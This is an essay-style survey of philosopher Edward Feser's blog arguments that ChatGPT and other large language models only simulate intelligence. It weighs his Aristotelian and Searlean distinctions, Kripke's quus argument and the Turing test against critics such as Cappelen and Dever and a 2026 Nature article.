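# Edward Feser's blog posts on ChatGPT, large language models and "artificial intelligence"

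## Feser's posts on AI and the distinctions they use

Edward Feser is an American Catholic philosopher who works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas and writes a blog on philosophy, theology and politics. He has argued there for years that computers simulate intelligence but do not have it. In February 2026 he applied the argument explicitly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

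The argument draws on the Thomist account of the human intellect, which Feser (2023) sketched in his post *The Thomist's middle ground in natural theology*. On this account, knowledge begins with the senses, and the intellect then abstracts concepts from sensations and mental images. A concept is not itself an image, because any picture of a triangle shows one particular shape, while the concept applies to every possible triangle. Thomists conclude that grasping an abstract concept is not the act of any bodily organ, including the brain, so they call the intellect immaterial.

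Feser therefore uses "intelligence" in a fairly exact sense. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) identifies its essence with three linked capacities: forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and inferring further propositions from those by logic. He had already explained the old phrase "rational animal" in the same terms in August 2025, in a post about how scientists observe things, so he did not devise the definition to exclude machines.

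A large language model (LLM) is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It converts its input into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each piece of text that could come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the text that actually followed and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that text more probable. To write an answer, the chatbot picks a likely piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the calculation. Further training, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, steers it toward useful replies. Feser denies that any of this amounts to grasping a concept.

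### The posts in order

Feser published the core of his case well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in a post called "Artificial intelligence and magical thinking". He compares AI to stage magic and holds that the currents in a computer, apart from its designers' intentions, have no more meaning than the currents in a toaster. In April 2019, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor quoted the then recent post at length and with full approval in *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys*, an article for Mind Matters, a news site that defends what it calls human exceptionalism.

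"Computer pseudoscience", which Feser's 2026 post lists as related reading, is his review of the economist Gary Smith's book *The AI Delusion*. Feser's *Review of Smith’s The AI Delusion* (2019) announced it on 6 September 2019, the day it appeared in the magazine City Journal. Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* (2019) reprinted part of it under its title that month. Feser's own contribution is mostly the philosophical framing. He argues that a computer understands the symbols it processes no better than a slide rule understands the numbers on its surface, and that the intelligence lies in the people who design and use it.

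Feser takes examples of computer failures from Smith. A program that searches stories for the word "betrayal" will miss stories about betrayal that never use the word and wrongly flag stories that use it for something else. Image-recognition software has labelled a pattern of black and yellow lines as a school bus. A data-mining program may link the temperature in an obscure Australian town to American stock prices, because it has no concept of weather or stocks that would let it rule out the link. He ends by warning that machines will always remain "infinitely dumber" than people.

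Some of the examples have aged better than others. The first describes a word search, but a current chatbot will readily name betrayal as the theme of a story that never uses the word. Feser anticipated this objection in 2019, arguing that better software would remove the glitches without changing the kind of thing the software does. That reply preserves the slide-rule point, but it also means the point never depended on the glitches.

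The next relevant post, "Substance, teleology, and intentionality", dates from 8 May 2023. Although ChatGPT was then half a year old and much in the news, the post is not a response to it. Computers appear only in a list of artificial objects and in one paragraph near the end, and chatbots do not appear at all. Feser also did not take up ChatGPT in the title or opening of any other post between 10 March and the end of that year, when he was writing mainly about Catholic doctrine, capital punishment, politics and the philosophy of science.

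He was also writing a book on the soul, *Immortal Souls: A Treatise on Human Nature*. He described it as a work in progress in July 2023, and by March 2025 he was giving interviews about the finished book. Chapter 3 defends the definition of intelligence given above, and chapter 9 discusses AI in a more detailed and academic way than the posts do.

Feser (2025) blogged about tariffs, just war, Pascal's Wager and many other topics, but no post title from February 2025 onward concerns AI until 7 February 2026. That day's post, his fullest blog statement on AI, responds to a *Nature* article whose four authors hold that AI already has human-level intelligence. It also refers readers to both chapters of the book. In *Leo XIV contra new Babel*, an essay circulating by 7 June, Feser (2026) mentioned AI only to complain that people on social media were treating Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical as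 mainly about AI.

The May 2023 post is about general metaphysics, but Feser's verdict about computers depends on how it classifies things.

### The vine, the hammock and the pile

Aristotle distinguishes natural objects from artificial ones in the *Physics*. Feser (2023) illustrates the difference in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* with a liana, the jungle vine on which Tarzan swings. A living liana sinks roots into the ground, draws up water and grows toward the forest canopy, and all of these tendencies come from within the plant. If Tarzan ties living lianas into a hammock, the vines have no tendency of their own to stay in that shape, and the hammock falls apart unless he keeps retying and pruning them.

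A vine is a substance in Aristotle's sense, meaning that its powers and ends are internal to it, while a hammock is an artifact, whose ends come from a maker or user. Feser gives three ways of making this distinction, which he considers closely related.

- **Change and stability.** The source of a substance's growth and persistence lies inside it. An artifact needs someone to impose order on it from outside.
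- **Form.** A substance has what Aristotelians call a substantial form, which shows itself in properties and powers that are more than the sum of those of its parts. An artifact has only an accidental form. Everything the hammock can do comes down to what the vines can do, plus Tarzan's intention to use them as a hammock.
- **Teleology**, or directedness toward an end. Growing toward the canopy is the vine's own end. Holding up a sleeper is Tarzan's.

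The vine's form shows in its powers, and the vine reaches its ends through them. The hammock's order instead starts in Tarzan's mind. He wants it to bear an adult's weight, and that determines which knots he ties and which parts he prunes.

The claim about form matters most for computers and is also the easiest to dispute. Someone who thinks that a plant's powers follow from the powers and arrangement of its cells will think that the vine and the hammock differ in complexity, and perhaps in history, but not in metaphysical rank. Feser states in this post that the vine's powers are irreducible, but he doesn't argue for it. For the related claim that biology cannot do without teleology, he points to his book *Aristotle's Revenge*.

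An aggregate also fails to be a substance. Suppose Tarzan forgets about the hammock, the vines die, and it all drops to the ground in a tangle. Feser's Aristotelian will say that no vines are left, only bits of fiber, and no hammock either, since nobody intends to use the pile as one. The pile is an aggregate. Its powers are the sum of its parts' powers, as with the hammock, but no mind has given it a purpose. If it happens to stop water from running between the trees, it works as if it were a dam, but it isn't one, because no person or beaver built it to be one.

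### The thought, the sentence and the rain cloud

Feser takes his other set of distinctions from John Searle, the American philosopher of mind and language who died in September 2025. In a notice of Searle's death, Feser wrote that Searle's books had influenced him enormously as a student and that Searle's lucid style was the main model for his own. Searle was not a Thomist, so a reader can accept his distinctions without first accepting Aquinas's philosophy.

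They concern intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, words and pictures. The thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about the Eiffel Tower, as are the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and a painting of the tower. A random string of letters or a splotch of spilled ink is not about anything.

Yet the sentence, as a row of marks, has no more meaning than the random string. It means something only because English speakers have conventions for using such marks to express thoughts. Searle calls this kind of meaning, which a thing has only because minds give it, derived intentionality. A thought has its meaning in itself, which Searle calls intrinsic intentionality. We use sentences to convey our thoughts, but we do not use thoughts to convey the contents of anything further.

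Feser also puts the contrast in terms taken from the Scholastic writer John Poinsot. A sentence is an "instrumental sign", one that is also something else, such as ink or noise, so its meaning has to come from elsewhere. A thought is a "formal sign", which is nothing over and above its content. Materialists will resist this last claim, since they take a thought to be a state of the brain as well.

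A dark cloud does not think, and nobody uses it as a word or picture to represent rain. We say that dark clouds mean rain because we know the two go together and infer one from the other. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which he insists is not real intentionality but only a handy way of talking, as when we say that water "wants" to get to the bottom of the hill.

### Why the mind is not a kind of computer

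What connects the two sets is directedness. Teleology is directedness toward an end, and intentionality is directedness toward the thing that one thinks or speaks of. Feser lines them up like this:

| Directedness | Physical object | Example | Intentionality | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | Substance | Living vine | Intrinsic | The thought that it will rain |
| Borrowed from a mind | Artifact | Hammock | Derived | The sentence "It will rain" |
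| Only apparent | Aggregate | Fallen pile | As-if | Dark clouds that "mean" rain |

The top row is basic in both cases, because Tarzan cannot make a hammock without vines, and a sentence cannot borrow a meaning unless some thought already has one. But Feser points out a limit to the parallel. A vine's directedness toward the canopy is not mental at all, so having ends of its own does not give a thing a mind. By the same reasoning, even a machine that somehow counted as a substance would not be a thinker for that reason alone.

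Feser then applies the scheme to the idea that the human mind is literally a computer. Human beings are rational animals and therefore substances, with their own ends and with powers that do not reduce to those of their parts. Computers are artifacts, whose ends come from us and whose powers do reduce to those of their parts. Searle reaches a similar verdict on the grounds that minds have intrinsic intentionality, while computers have at most the derived kind. Feser therefore concludes that calling the mind a computer is a category mistake, like seeing every college and library in Oxford and then asking where the university is. If he is right, faster chips and more memory would not make a computer a mind.

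Without a further premise, less of this carries over to chatbots than one might expect. Feser concludes in the post that a mind is not a kind of computer. Whether a computer could come to have a mind is a different question, and to answer it he needs the stronger premise that no artifact can ever have powers beyond those of its parts and the purposes of its users. He lists computers as artifacts at the start, along with tables and automobiles, but does not argue there that they must share the hammock's limits.

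A chatbot's sentences are also hard to classify. They are in English, so the conventions that give other sentences their derived meaning apply to them too. But Feser says that a sentence means what it does because people use it to express a thought, and when a chatbot produces a new sentence, perhaps nobody has had that thought yet. The sentence would then be a little like the cloud, with the reader supplying the meaning. Either way the meaning comes from human minds, so Feser's conclusion would still hold. But the distinctions he takes from Aristotle and Searle are older than machines that write fluent prose, and they don't fit these sentences neatly.

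Searle is also a less straightforward ally than the table suggests. Feser says in a parenthesis that the relation between Aristotelians and Searle on computers is more complicated, and refers to his article "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again". In a comment on Feser's (2017) post about that article, a reader tried to outline its argument and asked him whether the outline was on the right lines. In the reader's version, the brain would not be a digital computer if natural objects had no ends of their own, but it is one, so natural objects do have ends of their own. If this outline is even roughly right, Feser accepts that there is something like computation in nature, provided that nature is as Aristotle described it, but rejects the idea that computation could explain the mind in a world without built-in purposes.

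Feser finds support for the parallel in the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who opposes both Aristotle and Searle. Dennett starts from W. V. Quine's example of a foreign speaker who says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. No physical fact settles whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", so if the physical facts are all the facts there are, there is no fact of the matter about what anyone means. Dennett applies the same reasoning to natural functions and concludes that there is also no fact of the matter about whether the heart is *for* pumping blood. He therefore rejects both built-in purposes and built-in meanings for the same reason.

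It does support the pairing, but it doesn't settle whether Feser or Dennett is right. Feser accepts that physical facts leave meaning unsettled, but he regards Dennett's conclusion as incoherent and infers that thought is not physical. Dennett holds that everything is physical and denies intrinsic meaning to people as well as machines. If Dennett is right, the top row of the table is empty, and a computer's borrowed meaning doesn't distinguish it from us.

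## The argument from how computers work

Feser does not treat "AI only simulates intelligence" as a hypothesis that best explains how chatbots behave. In his February 2026 post, Feser holds that we know it already, because we know how computers work, and he calls it a "simple and straightforward conceptual point". He doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. Intelligence requires a grasp of meaning. An intelligent thing has concepts and reasons with them.
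2. A computer responds only to the physical properties of the symbols it processes, never to what they mean.
3. Machine learning does not change this.
4. A process that never responds to meaning cannot produce a grasp of meaning, however convincing its results.
5. Therefore AI, chatbots included, only simulates intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If that premise is true, nothing a machine does could count against the conclusion. Feser supports it mainly with an analogy.

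### The magician's methods

The analogy starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In the 2019 post that Mind Matters quotes, Feser says this could mean that people can mistake advanced technology for magic, which he accepts, or that such technology really is magic, which he finds silly. He thinks it equally silly to say that a machine running an advanced enough program really is intelligent. Penn and Teller work by sleight of hand and illusion. Those methods could not produce magic even if magic existed, so we know the show is not magic without investigating any particular trick, however convincing it is.

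This works for magic because "magic" means, in part, an effect that ordinary physical methods can't produce. Feser's own definition of intelligence contains no such condition. An airplane has no feathers and doesn't flap its wings, but that shows only that it doesn't fly the way birds do. Feser adds that mimicry is all that computer architectures are designed to achieve, but a designer's aim doesn't limit what a device does. People design light bulbs to give light, but the bulbs also warm the room. So Feser needs a claim about the mechanism, not just about its purpose.

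Feser argues that engineers build computers by exploiting a parallel between logical relations and causal ones. "A and B" is true only when A is true and B is true, and an AND gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If we read high voltage as "true", the gate seems to reason. But the voltages would be the same whether or not anyone read them that way. One could build the same gate out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set of rods and spools, and apart from its designers' intentions a Tinkertoy computer is "just a bunch of sticks moving around". Feser also compares a computer to scratch paper with logical symbols on it, where only the person who wrote the symbols is carrying out any logic.

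The scratch paper is the weaker comparison because it stays as the writer left it, while a computer can produce a conclusion that neither its designer nor its user had thought of. The Tinkertoy machine can do this too, but Feser argues that its result is a conclusion only for someone who reads the sticks as symbols.

### The word "love" and the concept LOVE

Feser, using Searle's terms, says that computers are sensitive to syntax (the shape and arrangement of symbols) but not to semantics (their meaning). The letters "love" usually express the concept LOVE, so a program that tracks the letters will mostly track the concept too, without having the concept. The match is imperfect because the letters also appear in tennis scores, where they mean zero, and many love poems don't contain them. Feser thinks this is why people can often get AI programs to make mistakes. He adds, as he did in 2019,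 that better software would only improve the simulation, because nothing in the machine's basic structure is sensitive to meaning.

Feser says that machine learning is in the same position as "the Turing machine model" that came before it. The contrast is slightly inaccurate, since a Turing machine is an abstract model of computation in general, and learning programs run on ordinary computers. He probably means the older approach of writing the rules by hand. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument, because a program that has learned its rules is still a program.

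Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, a newsletter essay, argues that "syntax but no semantics" no longer describes AIs. It uses the example of a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other, where a rattlesnake sits at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). In training, a language model learns for itself how to place words in a similar space with thousands of dimensions. Words with related meanings end up close together, so "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". Some models also accept images, so a user can point a phone at an apple and the model will name it.

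This does show that the "love" example is too simple for current systems. A language model adjusts its numbers for a word to the words around it, so "love" gets different numbers in a report from Wimbledon than in a sonnet, though the letters are the same. Feser could answer that these are still numbers, that a camera only supplies more of them, and that we are the ones who call one direction in the space "lethality".

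A thought experiment in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), makes Feser's case better than he does. If people had written exactly the same texts in a language that looked like English but meant something wildly different, a model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same internal settings and give the same outputs. So the model's outputs depend on the texts and not on what they mean.

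But the case is hard to imagine in any detail. People write "rain" where they do because of what the word means and what the weather is like, so if the meanings changed, the texts would too. Meaning therefore does shape the model, but only through the marks people write. Premise 2 still holds as a claim about each step of the processing. Premise 4 denies that a system can come to grasp meaning from its traces in text, and neither the Penn and Teller example nor the "love" example settles whether it can.

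### Adding and quadding

Feser has another reason to locate the meaning outside the machine. He thinks the physical facts about a computer don't settle even which function it computes, so the argument applies to arithmetic as much as to language. His 2026 post refers readers to two earlier posts on this, "Kripke contra computationalism" and "Do machines compute functions?". In the first, Feser (2012) takes the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke, by way of an article by Jeff Buechner. Kripke left most of it unpublished, but Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, later set it out from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. The argument is against functionalism, which treats a mental state as something like a state of a program, defined by what it does.

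Kripke invents an operation called "quus", which Feser also calls quaddition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Now take a machine that has so far handled only numbers below 57.

| Input | If it adds | If it quadds |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 7 | 19 | 19 |
| 56, 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68, 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything the machine has done fits both addition and quus. Running it on 68 and 57 doesn't settle whether it is adding, because for any machine there is some number it has never reached, and one can define a new quus that differs from addition there.

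Suppose the machine prints 5. A malfunction is a failure to do what the program requires, so we can't call this one without already knowing which program the machine is running, which is the point in question. If it was quadding, 5 is right and 125 would have been the malfunction. Gears stick and components melt in every real machine, but nothing physical in the machine marks these events as failures. Under a strange enough program, a stuck gear would be correct operation. Appealing to what the machine would have printed had it worked properly doesn't help, because "properly" assumes we know the program. We could ask the programmer, but Feser takes that to confirm his point, because the programmer's intentions aren't a physical property of the machine.

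Several readers of the 2012 post objected that one could look inside the machine. One of them, who had worked as a programmer for ten years, granted that inputs and outputs are ambiguous but said that logic gates are not, so anyone who found a calculator on an alien planet could work out whether it added or quadded. This seems right about what the machine will do, because a quadding circuit needs some part that behaves differently for numbers from 57 upward, and an engineer could find it.

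It is less clear that the wiring determines what counts as a mistake. A computer scientist in the same discussion remarked that all practical machines quadd, because they eventually run out of bits. The largest number that 32 bits can hold is 4,294,967,295. Adding 1 and keeping only 32 bits gives 0. We call this an overflow and treat it as a limit on a machine that adds. One could also say that the machine perfectly performs a different operation, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The circuit is the same under both descriptions, and we prefer the first because we wanted the machine to add.

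Another reader asked what a circuit computes if 0 stands for high voltage and 1 for low. The AND gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If high means "false", its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". Someone who knew everything about the wiring could still read the gate either way.

Some philosophers of computation do not accept that this defeats the ordinary view. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a minor addition to the standard account of physical computation lets it avoid Kripke's objection without becoming circular. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, holds that when scientists say which function a system computes, for instance in detecting edges, they describe a real feature of its causal organization, even though they idealize. On such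 views, people choose labels for a structure that exists independently of that choice.

The argument also fits language models poorly. A calculator's programmer can tell us that it is meant to add, but nobody at OpenAI wrote down the function that maps users' questions to ChatGPT's answers. Engineers chose a training procedure and some general goals, and training produced the function. If only intentions can settle what a machine computes, there are far fewer of them to settle what ChatGPT computes.

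### The neuron objection

Feser applies Kripke's argument to brains as well. If physical facts don't determine which program a computer runs, they don't determine which program a brain runs either, so a program in the brain can't explain the mind. Natural selection can't determine the program, he argues, because for any program it might have given us, another would have the same survival value. If God were the programmer, the meanings of our thoughts would be in God and not in us, and God would in effect be doing our thinking. Purposes built into nature could determine which program the brain runs, and Feser, as an Aristotelian, takes that idea seriously, but a materialist can't accept it.

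So on Feser's account a brain, considered purely as a physical system, can no more think than a computer can. In the comments on Feser's 2026 post, a reader turned this into an objection, posting what the reader presented as the response of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released a few days earlier. A neuron takes in electrical and chemical signals and gives out others, responding only to physical properties, and no single neuron grasps the thought about Vienna that it helps to produce. Yet Aquinas held that in this life the intellect can't think without images that the body supplies, which is why a brain injury can disrupt thinking. The objection is that if a brain that processes only "syntax" can serve an intellect, there is no clear reason why a computer couldn't.

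Another commenter, writing as a neuroscientist, replied that this is no problem for a Thomist. The commenter argued that no physical system, neurons included, works on meanings as such, which is why the intellect must be immaterial. On this view, the soul is the form that makes a human body a single living thing, not a user who could swap the brain for another device. A computer, by contrast, is an artifact that people have put together. The commenter compared asking why the soul couldn't use a computer instead to asking why a realistic painting of a fireplace doesn't heat the room.

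The reply is consistent and clears Feser of applying a double standard, but it makes his argument depend on much more. Premise 4 now covers brains as well as computers, so people count as intelligent only because something other than the brain's processing does the understanding. Someone who believes that neurons do our thinking has to reject the premise, since on that view neurons produce understanding while responding only to physics. Without the premise, the fact that computers also respond only to physics doesn't show that they lack intelligence. The immaterial intellect explains how people can understand, but to exclude machines Feser also needs his doctrine about the limits of artifacts (leaving aside whether God could give a machine a soul). He defends the wider account of human nature at length in *Immortal Souls*, but that is a different argument from the short one about how computers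 work.

Searle's way of distinguishing brains from computers doesn't require an immaterial intellect. Nonzero quotes him as holding in 1980 that "certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality". If so, brains might have a biological power that running a program doesn't confer. The commenter makes the related point that neural processing depends on the body, its environment and its development in ways that chips do not match. But anyone defending this view would still have to explain which of these differences produces meaning, and why.

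Kripke's argument might give the Thomist part of a case for the immaterial intellect. If physical processes never have a definite meaning and thoughts do, then thoughts are not physical processes. A reader of the 2012 post, borrowing from the philosopher James Ross, said that someone who squares a number really squares it, and doesn't merely happen to write down the right result. But Kripke's skeptic began by doubting that people's thoughts have a definite meaning. Perhaps you have always meant quus by "plus", and the words running through your mind are open to the same doubt. Feser says that the case against the computer model of the mind doesn't depend on how one solves that puzzle. An argument for the immaterial intellect does depend on it, because a materialist can follow Dennett and say that human meaning is no more definite than a computer's.

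### Do a chatbot's sentences mean anything?

A book's sentences have meaning even though the book understands nothing. The same could be true of a chatbot's outputs, so one can ask what they mean without first deciding whether chatbots think. Feser answers that the meaning comes from designers and users, which leaves open how much comes from each. Recent philosophers disagree about this, and some reject his answer altogether.

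Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the outputs have no meaning at all. They imagine a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She means the animal, but everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they will naturally take her to mean the equipment. Still, what she said seems false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. More generally, they argue that a word is a string of marks that could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and that the speaker's intentions tie it to one of them.

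These intentions needn't be conscious. A speaker can have them implicitly, by having inner states that correspond to words, track what the words mean and help cause what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even implicit intentions. The models break text into fragments that often aren't meaningful units, and their training rewards only the prediction of further fragments. The same kind of network can work on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it represents the data as language.

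Readers supply the missing meaning. If an ant happens to leave a trail in the sand that looks like Sita's sentence, we will read it as a sentence, although we know that the ant said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning", and think we give it to chatbots' output in the same way. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies that a bat can, we take "bat" to mean the animal because only that makes the reply relevant and likely to teach us something.

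This goes further than Feser, since it gives the designers no role and treats the users as only pretending. It also doesn't rely on Aquinas, because it doesn't require intentions to be immaterial. The drawback is that it depends on what is inside the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, for example, that a model encodes "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the word has. That is true of the vector a model starts with, but its later layers change the numbers to fit the context. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, as the AND gate does. But their argument would give no reason to deny that a machine with the right inner states meant what it said, while Feser's would.

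The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the designers a much larger role. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it shows "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth because its makers designed it to do that. The author imagines sharing an email account with his son, both of them called Samuel. If their bank wrote to "Samuel", the name would refer to one of them in particular, even if nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions behind the system would be enough. The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because its designers set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded.

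The essay also rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's explanation, that a model picks up names from its training texts much as people pick them up from each other. It objects that training uses the texts only as evidence about which words follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in a philosophy book while ignoring its content. The essay bases this objection partly on what ChatGPT said when asked, which is weak evidence.

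Feser could accept most of this, and it would help with sentences that nobody has thought before. But the thermostat's makers decided in advance what each reading would mean, and ChatGPT's makers did not do this for its sentences. To explain how their general aim applies to particular sentences, the essay says that the trained program has implicitly taken in "a semantics, a conception of the world, and inference". Feser could not grant that much to a machine he considers blind to meaning.

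In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject Feser's conclusion and hold that ChatGPT understands questions and has beliefs and desires. They accuse many skeptics of the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but also money. Likewise, a model can predict text and also understand it. Feser doesn't infer directly that a model lacks understanding because it predicts text, since he uses premise 4 to connect the two claims. But Cappelen and Dever would ask what justifies that premise, because assuming that a physical description of the processing leaves no room for understanding assumes the point in dispute.

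They also question whether our thoughts have meaning in themselves. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colors only because she has learned physics terms whose meaning other people had already fixed. Even the beliefs she gets through her senses owe their content to evolution, which shaped those senses. They argue that if Alex's beliefs can get their meaning from outside, ChatGPT's can too.

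The example shows that thoughts can get their content from elsewhere. Feser's distinction, however, is about whether a thing still needs somebody to interpret it to have meaning. Once Alex has learned about quarks, her thought is about quarks even if nobody ever interprets it, while ink on a page means nothing without readers or writers. Cappelen and Dever would group ChatGPT with Alex, and Feser would group it with the ink. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote as an opponent, takes a position between them. She holds that the outputs of language models are meaningful but that the models lack intentionality of their own, so it may make no sense to say that they understand.

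## What AI performance can show about intelligence

Feser's 2026 post responds to a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from what language models can do, rather than how they work, and conclude that current models already have general intelligence.

They define general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", a phrase Feser quotes. It requires ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They draw no exact line between having general intelligence and lacking it. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they think we can still recognize clear cases. For example, people have general intelligence,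 and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

Erika Johnson, who described the article for the authors' university, sets out the three levels into which they sort the evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
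- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 the authors credited the best models with the first two. They did not require the third, since few people reach it either. Johnson adds that other researchers at the university had run a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

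The authors answer sceptics mainly by asking whether we would raise the same objection to a person, or to another being we would call intelligent.

| Objection to language models | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and biases |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent |
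| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |

These answers vary in quality. The chess comparison does separate how well someone plays from how fast they learned. The answer about world models would not persuade Feser, because it depends on the premise that giving the right answers is enough, which he denies. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics point out that many human tasks involve a body.

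### Gold, water and the essence of intelligence

One of Feser's three objections to the definition is that it is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are normally just tasks that require intelligence. Dropping the word "cognitive" and keeping the list of domains would avoid the circularity.

He also finds the definition too broad. If a miner defines gold as a yellow metal, he can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite. (One of Feser's readers noticed that pyrite isn't a metal, but the example works if the definition is "yellow and shiny".) Likewise, Feser says, a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy the authors' definition, so they beg the question against anyone who thinks AI is a simulation. As evidence, he notes that they call calculators and chess programs "narrow" intelligences, though critics of AI deny that these are intelligent at all. This is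 a fair complaint about how they use the word "intelligence", but it matters less for *general* intelligence, which they agree calculators lack.

Feser's third and most interesting objection is that a definition should give a thing's essence, but the authors list only "proper accidents", features that follow from the essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, H2O, but these features are not what makes it water, since heavy water has them too. Likewise, we can do mathematics and science because we are intelligent, but what makes us intelligent is the capacity to form concepts and reason with them.

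Even if that is right, features that follow from an essence can be good evidence of it. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, because gold bends and pyrite shatters. Heavy water looks like water, but it is about a tenth denser and freezes at almost 4 °C. In both of Feser's examples, looking only at the surface leads to a mistake that further tests correct. One could defend the *Nature* article's call for many kinds of evidence on these grounds.

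Feser also needs a way to apply his own definition. He can tell by reflection that he has concepts. He can count infants and people with brain damage as intelligent, whatever they can currently do, because they belong to a rational kind, and he says that immaturity or injury may "block" abilities that would otherwise show. A commenter pointed out that injury can block logical reasoning as well as mathematics, so blocking does not distinguish the accidents from the essence. Feser also thinks he can exclude computers by looking at how they work.

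None of this would help us judge whether the alien on the radio was intelligent. We would not know what it was made of, or whether Aristotle would call it a substance. If it sent us a new theorem and answered our questions about it, we would conclude that somebody out there could reason, and it is hard to see what other evidence we could use. If we then learned that the sender was a machine, Feser would presumably credit its builders with the reasoning. So if his argument about mechanism works, he can apply his definition to a computer without looking at its behavior. But he could not recognize an unfamiliar intelligence that way.

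### What Turing's test was supposed to test

Feser says that the article's evidence "boils down to" the Turing test, and he refers readers to an older post, *Accept no imitations*, for his case against it. There Feser (2015) describes the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator types questions to a person and a machine in separate rooms and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and offered the test as a more precise replacement.

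Feser replies that asking whether a machine can pass for a human is different from asking whether it can think. Similarly, asking whether we could treat pyrite so that people would mistake it for gold is different from asking whether pyrite is gold. An expert could tell the two apart, but that doesn't weaken the comparison, because Turing wanted an interrogator with no expertise in machines.

Why might anyone think that the test bears on whether machines think? Feser considers three answers.

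Feser has most sympathy for the argument that Turing would have been least likely to give. Scholastic philosophers hold that *agere sequitur esse*, "action follows being", meaning that how a thing acts reflects what it is. Conversation is a typical act of an intelligent thing, so a machine that converses would seem to be intelligent. But Feser says that the principle covers only what a thing does by its own nature. A thrown stone has no power of flight, and the metal in a watch has no tendency of its own to tell the time. Likewise, machines converse only because we make them do so.

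Another answer is verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in how one would verify it. On this view, if conversation is the only way to check for intelligence, there is nothing more to intelligence than passing the test. Feser objects that the verificationist principle can't be verified, so it is meaningless by its own standard. He also doesn't think Turing relied on it.

Feser thinks Turing probably reasoned that science can study whether a machine passes the test but can't study anything further about whether it thinks, so we should stick to the test. Feser compares this to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp post because the light is better there.

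The Scholastic reply depends on the doctrine about substances and artifacts, so someone who doubts the doctrine can doubt the reply. "Left to itself" is also unclear, since a child who never hears speech won't converse either. Feser would say that a child has a natural tendency to learn language, which is plausible. But then we should ask what a machine can learn, not whether it would talk if nobody had built it.

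Feser leaves out a fourth answer, that behavior is fallible evidence of intelligence. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever without thinking that the infection *is* the fever, or that only thermometers reveal reality. The *Nature* article uses the same kind of inference, saying that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", and that the evidence accumulates. In 2026 Feser says that anyone who wants to make the Turing test relevant must appeal to verificationism or scientism, but this approach needs neither.

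It is also not quite true that all their evidence is a Turing test. Turing's judge asks whether the answers sound human, and a program can seem human by using tricks such as making typing errors. Sounding human doesn't help a program solve an olympiad problem, because the solution has to be correct.

William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, agrees with Feser that the Turing test concerns how we judge a thing and not what intelligence really is. But he thinks Turing was right that the judgment matters more, because people will treat the programs as intelligent whether or not they really are. That prediction may be correct, but it doesn't answer Feser's question of whether people would be mistaken to do so.

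### Two ways to be a sceptic

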